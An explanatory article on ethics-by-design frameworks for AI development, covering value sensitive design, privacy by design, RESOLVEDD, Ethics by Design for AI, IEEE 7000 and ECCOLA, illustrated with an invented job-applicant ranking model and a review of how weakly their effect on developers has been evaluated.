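# Ethics-by-design frameworks for AI development and whether they change what developers do

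## What ethics-by-design frameworks are, and what it would mean for one to work

An ethics-by-design framework is a set of values together with a procedure for applying them while people design and build an AI system. Most of the values are familiar, such as fairness, privacy, human oversight and avoidance of harm. The procedure, which a bare statement of principles lacks, sets out what steps the team should take and when, and usually ends with a written record. One example is RESOLVEDD, a nine-step method for making ethical decisions. A framework may include one or more ethics tools, which are single instruments such as a checklist, a deck of question cards, a template for documenting a dataset or a software package that compares a model's error rates across groups of people. Many tools are also available separately. The intended users are developers in a broad sense, including engineers,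 designers, product managers and anyone else who works on the system.

The argument for acting at the design stage is that many ethical problems start there and cost more to fix later. Vakkuri and Kemell (2019), in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, give the example of Amazon's recruiting system. Its developers trained it on past recruitment data dominated by men, and the resulting bias against women was discovered only afterwards. Such bias can arise without anyone intending it, because developers put values into a system through ordinary choices about data, defaults and targets. A framework is meant to lead them to make those choices knowingly. Companies and researchers commonly call this kind of practical work "responsible AI work", whether or not it follows a framework.

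However, a team can follow every step of a procedure and still build exactly what it would have built without it. This is the main reason these frameworks are hard to judge.

### Where the idea came from

Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s for computer systems in general, is the oldest direct ancestor of these frameworks. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, defines a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life, and divides the work into three kinds of investigation. In the conceptual investigation, designers identify whom the system affects, directly or indirectly, and which values are at stake. In the empirical investigation, they study those people through interviews, observation or experiments. In the technical investigation, they examine how features of the technology help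 or hinder a value, or build new features that support it. Designers move back and forth among the three.

Their early test case was the browser cookie, a small file that a website stores on a visitor's computer. The researchers divided informed consent into five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then assessed Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer against those criteria over a five-year period beginning in 1995. Users gained more options in that time, but the default in 1999 was still to accept every cookie without telling the user. The researchers then redesigned the open-source Mozilla browser, adding a sidebar that showed each cookie as it arrived and marked third-party cookies in red. Users could click a cookie to see controls for it. Evaluations during the work led the researchers to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, because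 people who face too many requests for consent start to answer automatically.

Ethical analysis clearly changed the product in this case. But the people who redesigned it were also promoting the method, so the case is poor evidence of what a team with a deadline and no commitment to the method would do.

Privacy by design is narrower and centres on one value. Ann Cavoukian developed it in the 1990s as Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario. *Privacy by Design* sets out her seven principles, including that organisations should prevent privacy breaches instead of repairing them and that people's privacy should be protected even if they do nothing. In October 2010 the world's data protection commissioners unanimously passed a resolution recognising the approach as an essential part of privacy protection, and the European Commission then included it in its plans for the General Data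 Protection Regulation. The phrase "ethics by design" seems to be a generalisation of Cavoukian's.

Two documents from 2019 applied this way of thinking to AI. The first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design*, from IEEE, a large international association of engineers, sets out eight general principles and calls on developers to adopt values-based design methods. One principle requires a system's creators to provide evidence that it is effective and fit for purpose, and the same could be required of the design methods. Vakkuri and Kemell judged that the guidelines offered developers very little they could act on.

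The European Union's expert group had the same worry about its own text. Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group, explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that its 52 members wanted to avoid yet another list of principles, since adherence to voluntary guidelines could turn into an "empty PR-exercise". They therefore moved from four ethical principles to seven requirements, and then to a list of concrete questions for practitioners. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), organisations piloted the question list from June to December 2019, and the group issued a final self-assessment checklist in July 2020. The Commission has since published guidance structured around the development process.

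### Three meanings of one phrase

Virginia Dignum, a computer scientist whose definitions much of this literature borrows, uses "ethics by design" in a different sense. Her lecture slides (Dignum, 2019) distinguish three terms. Ethics *by* design means building ethical reasoning into the system, so that the machine itself weighs moral considerations when it acts. *Ethics by Design* (Dignum, Baldoni and colleagues, 2018) uses the phrase this way, for methods that let autonomous agents reason about the ethics of their decisions and that keep their behaviour within moral bounds. Ethics *in* design covers the methods developers use to take ethical and societal implications into account as they work. Ethics *for* design covers codes of conduct, standards and certification, which concern the integrity of the people and institutions involved.

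In Dignum's scheme, a care robot that weighs a patient's privacy against their safety before calling a relative would be an example of ethics by design. A meeting in which the robot's developers ask whether it should be able to call relatives at all would be ethics in design, and a professional code that requires them to hold that meeting would be ethics for design. People now mostly use "ethics by design" to mean methods for developers, and the phrase has that meaning from here on.

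A test can show that a chatbot declines harmful requests, but not how its developers made their decisions. Its good behaviour may have nothing to do with any framework.

### Accountability, responsibility and transparency

Dignum also supplied the three principles that researchers most often use to describe what a framework should achieve: accountability, responsibility and transparency (ART). *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (Dignum, 2017) defines accountability as the need to explain and justify one's decisions and actions to those one deals with. Responsibility refers to the role of people, and to a chain linking what the system does to the use of data and to the actions of everyone involved in its decisions. Transparency is the need to describe, inspect and reproduce the mechanisms by which a system decides and learns, and it also covers how people govern the data.

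These definitions sometimes apply to people and sometimes to machines. Dignum, for example, wants accountability from the algorithm as well as from its makers. A study of developers needs definitions that cover only people, so Vakkuri and Kemell reworked the terms. They treat accountability as externally motivated, meaning that a developer is answerable to others for a decision and has a duty to explain and justify it. In slides from a 2026 University of Edinburgh course, those others are a forum that can question the actor, who must explain and may face consequences. Responsibility is internal. It is the developer's own sense of obligation towards the people the system affects, and Vakkuri and Kemell's rough test for it is whether developers would be happy to use their own system.

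They also distinguish two kinds of transparency. Product transparency means that people can inspect and understand the system's data, model and outputs. Process transparency means that there is a record of who made which design decisions and why. Published guidelines often include both without separating them. The IEEE's principle that the basis of a particular decision should always be discoverable concerns the product, while the European guidelines state, under the heading of accountability, that auditors should be able to assess algorithms, data and design processes.

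Suppose a city has a team build a model that ranks applicants for social housing. The team's log records which engineer proposed using postcode as an input and when, which colleague objected, and why the team went ahead. The model is a large neural network whose rankings nobody can explain to an applicant, so the process is transparent but the product is not. If the team had used a short points table with published weights, applicants could have recomputed their own scores, but the process would have been opaque if nobody had recorded who chose the weights or why. Even a detailed log doesn't make anyone accountable if no tenant, auditor or manager has the standing to question what is in it. An engineer may also feel responsible for families who end up too low on the list without being accountable to anyone.

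Studies that report "more transparency" or "more responsibility" after a team adopts a framework may be describing quite different achievements, some of which involve no change to the AI system.

### The chain from framework to benefit

For a framework to do what its advocates hope, five things have to happen in order:

1. Developers use the framework.
2. In using it, they notice an ethical issue.
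3. They make a different decision because of what they noticed.
4. The decision changes the system.
5. The people the system affects are better off.

The housing team might never open the question cards (link 1), or might work through them and see nothing wrong with using postcodes (link 2). It might see that postcodes stand in for ethnicity but keep them because accuracy drops without them (link 3). It might decide to drop them but find that another department has already settled the data format (link 4). Or it might remove them and leave applicants no better off, because income and household size carry much the same information (link 5). Even if each link held four times in five, given that the one before it held, the whole chain would hold only about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

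Each link also involves a comparison with what would have happened without the framework. A team that notices an issue during an ethics session might have noticed it in testing a month later. The fourth link is also hard to assess when a team decides not to build the system at all. That could be the best result a framework ever produces, but inspecting finished products would not reveal it.

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, recommend that anyone evaluating a tool first write out such a chain as a "theory of change". They give the example of a template for documenting datasets. If dataset creators use the template to record relevant characteristics, and if practitioners read that record before deciding to use the data, then practitioners will train models only on data that suit the task. Writing out the chain makes its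 weak points easy to find. The creators' expertise affects which characteristics they think are relevant, and a practitioner who learns that a dataset is unsuitable may have no alternative. Evaluators can then try to measure whether each condition holds, or at least state which ones they are assuming.

### Usability, efficacy and effectiveness

An evaluation of a tool can stop at usability, continue to efficacy, or go as far as effectiveness. Usability is whether, and how easily, people can use the tool. Efficacy is whether it can produce the desired result under ideal conditions, typically in a laboratory. Effectiveness is whether it causes the desired change in real use.

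Berman and colleagues point out that having a practitioner follow a tutorial and explore a dataset with a fairness toolkit, alone at a computer much like the one at work, is a reasonable test of whether practitioners will be able to operate the toolkit. But it is a bad test of effectiveness, because it leaves out everything else that shapes the finished system, including the manager who must approve the time, the colleagues who must act on the result, and competing deadlines. Usability can even conflict with effectiveness. Tool designers often promise that their tools will fit existing workflows and require little or no extra code, yet people usually make ethics tools because existing workflows do not produce responsible systems.

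Berman and colleagues searched for AI ethics tools between October and December 2022 and found 243. They excluded those that were unavailable, off topic or not directly usable, which left 145. From these they chose a varied set of 27, with 37 associated publications. Industry had produced 15 of the 27. Ten were software toolkits, six were documentation formats or similar "transparency artifacts", and five were workshop guides. Most of the evaluations were small and qualitative, using interviews, workshops, think-aloud sessions or worked examples. They tended to observe one person using one tool, often on a widely used public dataset such as the 1994 US census, and several recruited computer science students or people from the evaluators' own company. Only four of the 37 publications directly discussed effectiveness.

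Those figures describe the field at the end of 2022, and the sample was not meant to be statistically representative. It also excludes 17 high-level frameworks because someone would first have to turn them into working procedures, so the count covers tools more than whole frameworks. Within those limits the finding is hard to dispute, and the researchers had no motive to belittle the work, since several of them had helped build such tools.

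In *The Third Moment of AI Ethics*, Hladikova, Wang and Martinho (2025) argue that the field has moved from writing principles to making tools and should now fit those tools to particular industries. They built an online guide with a section on self-driving cars and surveyed 40 companies in that business in January 2024. They received nine responses, seven of them complete. The respondents found the guide relatable and asked for more detail and examples. This feedback is useful to the guide's makers, but nine self-selected respondents provide only weak evidence of whether developers might take up the guide, which is just the first step toward changing what they do.

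### How far each kind of evidence can reach

An evaluator who wants to go further faces a trade-off between causal evidence and realism. Randomly assigning participants to work with or without a tool gives good grounds for saying that the tool caused any difference, but the task will be artificial. Following several teams through months of ordinary work avoids that artificiality, but makes it harder to separate the tool's effect from everything else that influences those teams. Berman and colleagues describe both designs and expect that neither will be enough alone. The existing evidence on ethics-by-design frameworks varies in the same way.

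| Kind of evidence | Links it can reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical argument | None directly; it predicts which links will hold or break | A prediction still needs a test |
| Case studies of teams | Use, noticing and, with good records, decisions and system changes | Usually no comparable team working without the framework |
| Experiments on judgement | Noticing and stated decisions | People may not do what they say they would do |
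| Experiments on output | Changes in what developers produce | Short tasks, few of the pressures of a workplace |
| Interviews and surveys | Use, and developers' own accounts of noticing and deciding | Memory, and the wish to look good |
| Published documents and code | Use, and changes that leave a public trace | The reasons for a change, and all unpublished work, stay hidden |
| Compulsory rules | Use on a large scale; later links if someone compares before and after | Compliance on paper can pass for use |

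There are enough interviews and surveys for *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) to review half a decade of research on companies. Evidence on the fifth link is the hardest to get by any method, because it requires data on the people a system affects. In the housing case, that means data on who got a home, who waited and who had a wrong decision corrected. Developers seldom have this data. Berman and colleagues add that researchers had not yet agreed on what to measure in the development process or its outcomes, or on what would count as a control group.

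## RESOLVEDD, a nine-step method for ethical decisions

RESOLVEDD began as a way of teaching business ethics. Raymond Pfeiffer and Ralph Forsberg, who taught philosophy at Delta College in Michigan, wanted undergraduates with no background in the subject to be able to work through moral problems at work. *Ethics on the Job* (Pfeiffer and Forsberg, 1993) is a short textbook on the method, with many case studies for students to practise on. Pfeiffer's *Curriculum Vitae* (2014) lists a 1992 article on the strategy in the journal *Teaching Philosophy*, three later editions of the textbook and a companion volume on health care.

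None of this had anything to do with software. Vakkuri and Kemell, who study software development at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland, adopted the method in 2019 mainly because it requires no knowledge of philosophy, which few software engineering degrees teach. The existing tools for AI ethics were also immature or untested. In their first paper on RESOLVEDD, which shares its main title with the IEEE guidelines, Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019) add that developers prefer simple, practical methods if they use methods at all, and that users can freely modify the nine steps. Someone who has completed the steps should also be able to explain and justify the decision to others.

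### The nine steps, with an invented example

Each letter of the name stands for a step: review, estimate, solutions, outcomes, likely impact, values, evaluate, decide, defend. In *No Easy Answers*, a review of the textbook's second edition, Burch notes that users need not take the steps strictly in order.

In an invented example, a product manager, a designer and two engineers are building a model that ranks job applicants. Recruiters will read only the applications that score above a cut-off. Three weeks before launch, one of the engineers tests the model on old applications that experienced recruiters have already judged. The model scores 75% of the qualified men above the cut-off, but only 60% of the qualified women. The team decides to work through RESOLVEDD.

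1. *Review the details of the case.* The user writes down the relevant facts. The team records the two percentages, the launch date it has promised to its first client, and the number of applications the client expects. This is about 1,000 a month, including roughly 100 from qualified men and 100 from qualified women. The team also notes that it doesn't know why the model gives women lower scores.

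2. *Estimate the conflict or problem.* The user states the main ethical problem. The team first writes "the model is biased", which is true but leaves out what makes the decision hard. Its second version is that keeping the promised date would mean rejecting, unread, 40 of every 100 qualified women but only 25 of every 100 qualified men.

3. *List the main possible solutions.* The team comes up with four: launch the model unchanged, lower the cut-off for everyone, lower it for women only, or postpone the launch by six weeks and retrain the model.

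4. *State the important and probable outcomes of each solution.* The engineers rerun their test with a lower cut-off. The model now finds 84% of qualified men and 75% of qualified women, but recruiters would have to read 450 applications a month instead of 300. Nobody can say in advance what retraining would achieve.

5. *Describe the likely impact of each solution on the main people's lives.* Burch finds the difference between this step and the previous one unclear. One workable reading is that outcomes are events, while impacts are what those events do to particular people. The team writes that a qualified woman whom the model rejects will probably never learn why. It also works out that 150 extra applications, at four minutes each, would cost the client's recruiters ten hours a month.

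6. *Explain the values that each solution upholds and violates.* Launching unchanged would keep a promise but be unfair to women. Lowering the cut-off for women only would give qualified men and women the same chance of being read, but it would treat a man and a woman with identical scores differently, which may be unlawful.

7. *Evaluate the solutions.* The user now weighs the outcomes, impacts and values together. The team quickly rules out launching unchanged, and it rules out separate cut-offs because it can't get legal advice in time. One engineer wants to postpone. The other three members reply that the client would then carry on with its present screening, whose error rates nobody has measured.

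8. *Decide.* The user states the chosen solution, fills in its details and justifies it. The team will launch on time with a lower cut-off for everyone. The product manager will tell the client about the remaining gap of nine percentage points, and the engineers will retrain the model over the following six weeks. If the gap is then still above three points, the team will switch the ranking off.

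9. *Defend the decision against objections to its main weaknesses.* The designer objects that the client could simply raise the cut-off again to save those ten hours. The team has no good answer, so it locks the setting. The engineer who wanted to postpone objects that the team is knowingly launching a product that works less well for women. The others answer that the new cut-off will reject fewer qualified people of either sex than the original plan, and that the client will know about the gap. The engineer isn't persuaded, and the team writes that down too.

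The resulting paper trail consists of the notes from all nine steps. Its central page might look like this:

| Solution | Qualified men and women found, per 100 of each | Applications to read each month | Main value upheld | Main value violated | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch unchanged | 75 and 60 | 300 | Keeping a promise | Fairness to women | Rejected by all four |
| Lower the cut-off for everyone | 84 and 75 | 450 | Keeping a promise | Fairness to women, though less severely | Chosen, three to one |
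| Lower the cut-off for women only | 75 and 75 | 375 | Equal chance of being read | Same treatment for the same score | Rejected: legal doubt |
| Postpone and retrain | Unknown | Unknown | Avoiding a known harm | Keeping a promise | Rejected, three to one |

An auditor who read these notes a year later would learn that the team knew about the gap before launch, which alternatives it rejected, and who disagreed. Without them, the auditor might find only a changed number in a configuration file. This transparency of process is the method's most dependable product. But the notes could look much the same if the team had decided first and filled in the steps afterwards.

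### What the method leaves to its users

RESOLVEDD prescribes no values or ethical theory, so users bring their own values or choose a theory to apply. The nine steps therefore provide no way to tell which of two conflicting decisions is better. A different team with the same test results could give the most weight to the promised date, argue in step 9 that human recruiters may well be worse, and launch the model unchanged, with equally complete notes.

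This openness makes the method easy to adopt, because people who disagree about moral theory can still use it together. It also means that RESOLVEDD supplies the procedure for an ethics-by-design framework but not the values. A company that adopts it must get those from somewhere else, such as its own principles or the European Union's seven requirements. The textbook gives students some help by introducing ethical principles before the method, in two chapters that Burch calls "fairly heavy going", but developers who borrow only the nine steps don't get that help.

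A complete novice may also struggle to use the method well. Shim and Cho (2009), in *An Exploration of the Teaching/Learning Methods of Bioethics Appropriate for Ethical Theories*, describe RESOLVEDD as an analysis of two sources of moral justification, consequences and principles, and say that users need to understand both kinds of ethical theory, as well as the relevant science, to apply it successfully. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the method's appeal to software researchers. Probably anyone can fill in all nine steps, but what they write under "values" depends on what they already know. In the hiring example, someone had to see that an equal chance of being read and equal treatment of equal scores are different kinds of fairness, and that the team couldn't have both with this model.

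RESOLVEDD does not settle ethical questions for its users. A member of one of the five student teams that later tried it complained that it "didn't give us any answers to anything". It is hard to see how a method could give answers without also prescribing values.

In practice, the person who works through the steps may lack the power to act on the result. RESOLVEDD deals with personal ethical problems at work. In the textbook's central case, a supervisor suggests that a middle manager push out a poor performer by moving him around the least desirable jobs. The students whose analysis appears in the book conclude that the manager should gently persuade the supervisor that this is unethical, and propose a way for the worker to improve. The only other option they discuss is to obey, which they reject as repugnant. Burch points out that persuasion may fail, and that in a tight labour market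 obeying might be the only viable course. Developers are often in the manager's position. If the product manager in the hiring example had insisted on launching unchanged, the other three would have had a well-argued case, but the method has no step for what to do next.

Burch also thought the book needed some examples of real problems that people had solved with the strategy. Its many cases give students plenty to argue about, but they are not evidence that the method works outside a classroom.

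### An assessment from biology teaching

Biology educators took an interest in RESOLVEDD well before software researchers did. Vakkuri and Kemell cite Johansen and Harris's *Teaching the Ethics of Biology* (2000) as an application of the method in teaching. They report praise for how the method leads users to describe several solutions to a problem and several viewpoints on it, but also criticism that it takes a lot of time and gives users no feedback on whether they have succeeded in putting ethics into practice.

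These remarks probably do not rest on a classroom trial. The article's abstract describes a discussion of ethical principles and models of decision-making, and mentions no trial. Shim and Cho report that Johansen and Harris present RESOLVEDD alongside a ten-step model of moral reasoning and then propose a shorter method of their own. Johansen and Harris's comments are therefore best read as two educators' assessment of the method, not a measurement of its effect on students.

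Even so, both criticisms are plausible. The ten-step model includes working out who should make the decision, carrying it out and reviewing its results. RESOLVEDD ends when the user has defended the decision in writing, so it has no step for finding out whether the decision was a bad one. The hiring team planned to measure the gap again after six weeks, but that was the team's own idea. A team could easily add such a review, since users may modify the steps.

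The time the method takes is harder to fix. Nine steps are likely to be an even bigger burden for a team three weeks from launch than for students in a course with time set aside for ethics. Johansen and Harris propose a five-step alternative, ABCDE (arguments, both sides, costs and benefits, decision, evaluation). *Suggested Ethical Decision-Making Framework* (Grigg-Branchflower, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) still recommends it to biology students as the most approachable of several frameworks for use in a laboratory. In this version, students finish by asking whether the process and the decision were fair, and what they could do about any serious unfairness.

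### Data and models

The most serious gap for AI developers is technical. Vakkuri and Kemell note that RESOLVEDD deals with a system's overall design but not with its data or algorithms, which is unsurprising for a method from business ethics. In the hiring example, the engineer had compared the results for men and women before the team began the nine steps. No step requires users to make that comparison, to ask who judged the old applicants "qualified" and whether those judgements were fair, or to investigate why the model gives women lower scores. If the engineer hadn't run the test, the team might have spent step 2 on another problem, such as how to word rejection emails, and still have completed the method correctly. The notes also provide no transparency of product, since they don't explain the model's rankings. Methods made for AI are meant to close this gap by having developers answer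 questions about data and models at the stages of work where they arise.

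## Frameworks that follow the development process

Teams use RESOLVEDD after someone has noticed a problem. Other frameworks follow the ordinary stages of development and give people something to do at each one, even if nobody has noticed a problem yet. Ethics by Design for AI lists tasks for every phase of a project. IEEE 7000 is an engineering standard for turning the values of the people a system affects into technical requirements. ECCOLA is a deck of question cards for teams that work in short cycles, while datasheets and model cards are documents that accompany data and models. Each would have given something different to the hypothetical hiring team whose model identified 75% of qualified men but only 60% of qualified women.

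### Ethics by Design for AI

Philip Brey and Brandt Dainow, who work on the ethics of technology, developed this framework between 2019 and 2021 in SHERPA and SIENNA, two EU-funded research projects. They then turned it into a guidance note, *Ethics By Design and Ethics of Use Approaches for Artificial Intelligence* (Dainow and Brey, 2021), for researchers who apply to Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme. The European Commission's research department requested the note and coordinated the work, but the disclaimer states that the note "does not constitute official EU guidance", and applicants do not have to follow it. The published version contains what appear to be two reviewers' comments, left by accident in the section on privacy, including a request for advice tailored to different types of data. A later guide, AI4People's *Towards an Ethics by Design Approach for AI* (2024),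 follows the note's definition of ethics by design.

The framework has six values:

- respect for human agency, which covers autonomy, dignity and freedom
- privacy and the careful handling of data
- fairness
- the well-being of individuals, society and the environment
- transparency
- accountability, together with human oversight

The note's values overlap heavily with the seven requirements of the EU's expert group, whose work it builds on. Each value leads to several requirements, and each requirement leads to tasks at particular points in the project. Transparency, for example, includes the requirement that users know they are dealing with an AI system. During design, developers look for anything in the system that people could mistake for a human. A label may not be enough, since some people do not know what "chatbot" means. During testing, developers check whether users realize they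 are dealing with AI.

The 63 tasks are spread over six phases, which teams can repeat or reorder to suit how they already work. The hiring team would go through the phases roughly as follows.

1. *Objectives (2 tasks).* The team compares the system's purpose with the six values and consults people from outside the project. If the purpose is fundamentally incompatible with the values, the project should not proceed. The hiring team would run into difficulty here, because one requirement rules out systems that decide important matters in someone's professional life without human oversight or a means of redress. Recruiters never see an application below the cut-off, so the model alone rejects it.

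2. *Requirements (5 tasks).* The team assesses the ethical risks of its design plan and writes an implementation plan that names who will carry out and monitor each later step. It also considers how much explanation the system owes people. Dainow and Brey contrast a system that approves loans, which must be able to explain every decision, with one that manages appointments, where less is at stake. Ranking job applicants is closer to approving loans, which might lead the team to choose a simpler model.

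3. *High-level design (21 tasks).* Developers plan the features that the values call for, such as logs, explanations and ways for people to override the system. The hiring team could let recruiters open applications below the cut-off and give rejected applicants a way to ask for a second look.

4. *Data collection and preparation (6 tasks).* Developers assume that any data are biased or incomplete until they have shown otherwise. The hiring team would have to ask who judged the old applicants "qualified", and whether those recruiters had favoured men.

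5. *Detailed design and development (21 tasks).* Developers build the system, document the code and check the algorithm for bias. One way to do this is to change only the applicant's sex on an application and see whether the score moves.

6. *Testing and evaluation (8 tasks).* The team tests the system against its ethical requirements as well as its functional ones, and treats any failure as seriously as a bug.

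A team following this sequence should find the gap between men and women in phase 4 or 5, when there is still time to retrain the model. The original team found it three weeks before launch, because one engineer happened to run a test.

The reasoning behind the framework is almost the opposite of RESOLVEDD's. Brey and Dainow think that engineers generally lack the skills for ethical analysis, and that giving them tasks works better than asking them to deliberate. Someone else does most of the philosophy beforehand, and developers receive something much like a security or reliability requirement.

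The process leaves several records, including the implementation plan, the logs that developers build into the system, and a document listing the project's ethical requirements and how the team met them. The note also has a sample checklist for the objectives phase, with "yes" and "no" columns. Only the "no" column has a prompt for an explanation, so a team that answers "yes" to the statement that its system avoids algorithmic bias need not write down how it knows, although tasks in later phases call for that evidence.

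The framework acknowledges that no design can guarantee an ethical result, because the way people use a system can override the designers' efforts. The hiring team's client, for instance, could change the cut-off. The framework also acknowledges that its requirements are not technical specifications and need interpretation. The hiring team could not determine from the 63 tasks whether a gap of nine percentage points is tolerable.

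Brey and Dainow also respond to the criticism that their framework fixes its values in advance. They say that there is a broad international consensus on the values and that teams may add or drop some. However, they have worked out tasks only for their own six values, so a team that adds one has to work out the tasks for it. Another criticism is that the framework leaves too little room for reflection. They reply that routine issues, such as biased data, need little reflection. They recommend that an ethicist look for unusual issues near the start, and several tasks involve talking to stakeholders.

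Their third reply, to critics who find the framework cumbersome, is weaker. They say that even half a percent of the time spent on a project lasting several person-years could amount to weeks or months. But five person-years are about 1,100 working days, and half a percent of that is five and a half days, or about 40 minutes for each of the 63 tasks. A full month of work would require a project of about 18 person-years. Some tasks will be irrelevant to any given project, and a team has to learn the framework only once, but a team that takes it seriously will probably still need several times the suggested half a percent.

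### IEEE 7000

IEEE 7000-2021 sets out a process that each project uses to identify its own values. Sarah Spiekermann, a professor of information systems in Vienna, was vice-chair of the group that wrote it and produced the first draft in 2017. As she recounts in Technology and Society, the group decided early on that the standard should not be primarily about AI or ethical algorithms, so it applies to products and services of all kinds. Because it is so broad, it contains no specific guidance on designing algorithms to be fair or to protect privacy. IEEE approved the standard, which is voluntary, in June 2021, and the international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), followed in November 2022.

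The standard consists of five processes. In the first four, the organisation describes how and where people will use the system, gathers and ranks the values at stake, turns them into requirements, and designs the system around the risk of failing to meet those requirements. In the fifth, transparency management, the organisation records and shares all of this.

*Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) describes a new kind of specialist, the Value Lead, who guides the work and knows moral philosophy as well as having a good grasp of system development. The Value Lead is a facilitator and explicitly not "the person in charge of ethics", since managers, developers and product managers all share the work.

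To gather values, the project team and a broad group of stakeholders answer three questions, each based on a moral theory:

- What good or bad effects would the system have if people used it on a large scale? (utilitarianism)
- What would it do to people's character in the long run? (virtue ethics)
- Which of the values it affects are so important to the team's members that they would want society to preserve them? (duty ethics)

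If the local culture has its own ethical tradition, the team adds a fourth question based on it. In the hiring example, the question about character might well produce the most surprising answers. Recruiters who read only what the model selects could lose the habit of judging for themselves, and applicants could learn to write for the model.

Spiekermann and Winkler want stakeholders to answer before seeing a ready-made list of values, because a list may influence what they notice. Their evidence is a student exercise on a system for tracking customers' location inside a fashion shop. Students who had read a list that included privacy named privacy as the main ethical challenge. Students who had not read the list, but had visited the shop and talked to its elderly customers, chose helpfulness as the most important value. The recommendation is sensible, but the exercise does not isolate the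 effect of the list, since talking to the customers could easily explain the difference.

Spiekermann and Winkler (2020), in *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design*, applied an earlier version of the method to a start-up that offered video consultations with doctors. The company's business plan contained 12 values, such as efficiency and convenience. Stakeholder representatives came up with 467 possible effects on values, 253 positive and 214 negative. Some were effects on people's character. For example, doctors who rated one another might become competitive or dishonest, and patients might lie to get a quick sick note.

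The value expert, as the Value Lead was then called, spent several days grouping these effects into 14 clusters, each around one core value. The expert did this partly by counting which values came up most often. Spiekermann and Winkler warn that frequent values can overshadow essential ones, so experts should trust their own judgement and then check the result with the stakeholders. The clustering therefore depends a good deal on one person.

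The organisation's leaders then work with stakeholder representatives to rank the clusters. The criteria include whether the organisation is using people merely as a means to an end, whether its leaders can personally accept responsibility for the ranking, and whether it has considered existing ethical guidelines. The start-up's chief executive ranked equality first, so that patients would have the same access to good specialists whatever their income or insurance. The design could therefore hide a patient's insurance status from the doctor on the call.

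Spiekermann and Winkler say that leaders should rank values, and that the method does not treat them as trade-offs. But leaders can't tell from a ranking how much of one value to give up for another. The hiring team could rank fairness above recruiters' time and still not know whether to spend ten or a hundred extra hours a month narrowing the gap.

The next step makes the values testable. Each one leads to what the standard calls an ethical value requirement, which may be technical or organisational and may include a numerical threshold. Developers then ask what could prevent the system from meeting the requirement, and design a control for each threat. A numbered chain in a document called the Value Register links every control to the value it serves. An entry for the hiring model might look like this:

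- *Value 1:* a fair hearing for every applicant.
- *Quality 1.1:* qualified women are as likely as qualified men to reach a recruiter.
- *Requirement 1.1.1:* the difference between the two rates is at most three percentage points.
- *Threat:* the recruiters who judged the old applications favoured men, and the model has learned to do the same.
- *Control:* two recruiters judge a sample of those applications again without seeing names, and developers retrain the model on the new judgements.

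If this entry had existed, the original team's compromise, a lower cut-off for everyone, would have failed a written requirement because it left a nine-point gap. The team could still have launched, but the register would have shown that it knew the requirement had not been met.

Good thresholds take care to write because a small test can show a gap by chance. If the model really finds 75% of both groups, and the team tests it on 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women, the test would still show a gap of six points or more about one time in three. To test a limit of three points properly, the team would need several thousand qualified applicants of each sex, which would take years to collect from its first client.

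The standard works best in organisations that already take ethics seriously. ISO/IEC/IEEE list five policies that make it easier to apply, including commitment from the top and enough time and resources for defining ethical requirements, but Spiekermann and Winkler describe these as conditions that organisations must meet. They also report that when a telemedicine company used the method after fixing its business purpose, its managers were less willing to change course. The hiring team, with a promised launch date three weeks away, would be in the same position. Outside suppliers also make the standard harder to apply, because an organisation needs access to their systems to know whether those systems undermine its values, and many suppliers will refuse.

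A team can use only part of the method, and can use it on an existing system. *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations* (2025) applied the method's way of identifying values to conversations with a career-counselling chatbot, to find out which values mattered and which features of the chatbot worked against them.

### ECCOLA and ethical user stories

Many software teams could not easily fit several days of sorting values into their schedule. They use agile methods, working in short cycles called sprints, delivering something that works at the end of each one, and revising their plans as they go. The University of Jyväskylä researchers who had tried RESOLVEDD on student teams concluded that AI developers needed their own method, and designed one for agile work. *ECCOLA* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2021) presents this method, a deck of 21 cards based mainly on the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*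 and the EU expert group's guidelines.

The cards cover eight themes: analysis, transparency, safety and security, fairness, data, agency and oversight, well-being, and accountability. Transparency has the most cards, with six. Each card explains why an issue matters, lists things to do or ask, gives a practical example, and has space for notes. The card on privacy and data, for instance, has questions about whether the system uses personal data and why, whether the team has told users, and who makes decisions about collecting data.

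Before the project begins, everyone who will use the cards reads the whole deck and helps to sort it into piles for the early, middle and late stages. Each sprint then has three steps:

1. *Prepare.* The team chooses the cards that are relevant to the coming work and notes briefly why it has selected some and left out others.
2. *Review.* Team members keep the chosen cards at hand while they work, and write on them what they did and discussed.
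3. *Evaluate.* The team checks that it has done what it planned, and revises the selection for the next sprint.

The annotated cards form a record of choices and trade-offs. Like RESOLVEDD, ECCOLA provides no answers, but its questions are about AI and come up during the work. The hiring team might pick the cards on data for a sprint spent importing old applications, and those on fairness and human oversight when it sets the cut-off.

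Choosing cards keeps the method light, but it is also the method's main weakness, because a team that has not noticed a problem may put aside the card that would have revealed it. The hiring team could decide that fairness has nothing to do with a sprint on the recruiters' screen, although the number of applications on that screen determines whose applications get read. If the team writes down why it left a card out, a later reader can question the decision, but only after the sprint is over.

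A note on a card also doesn't require anyone to write code. Agile teams generally work from a list of tasks called a backlog, and many of the entries are user stories, short statements of what a particular kind of user wants and why. *Making ethics practical* (Halme, Jantunen and colleagues, 2024) proposes using the same format for ethical issues. An ethical user story has the usual three parts ("As a…, I want to…, so that…"), acceptance criteria that define when the work is finished, and an added field, the ethical reference, that links the story to a card or principle. The reference can come from any ethical framework, but the researchers recommend one that suits the project.

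Their example comes from a real project to manage passenger flow through a harbour, where the customer wanted the system to be ethical. The user story's author started from ECCOLA's card on privacy and data and imagined a passenger who does not want the system to store personal data unnecessarily, in case someone steals or misuses it. The acceptance criteria require the system to follow EU data protection law, the operator to communicate its privacy policy, and identifying data to be made anonymous or destroyed within the legal time limit. A developer can work on this story much as on any other item.

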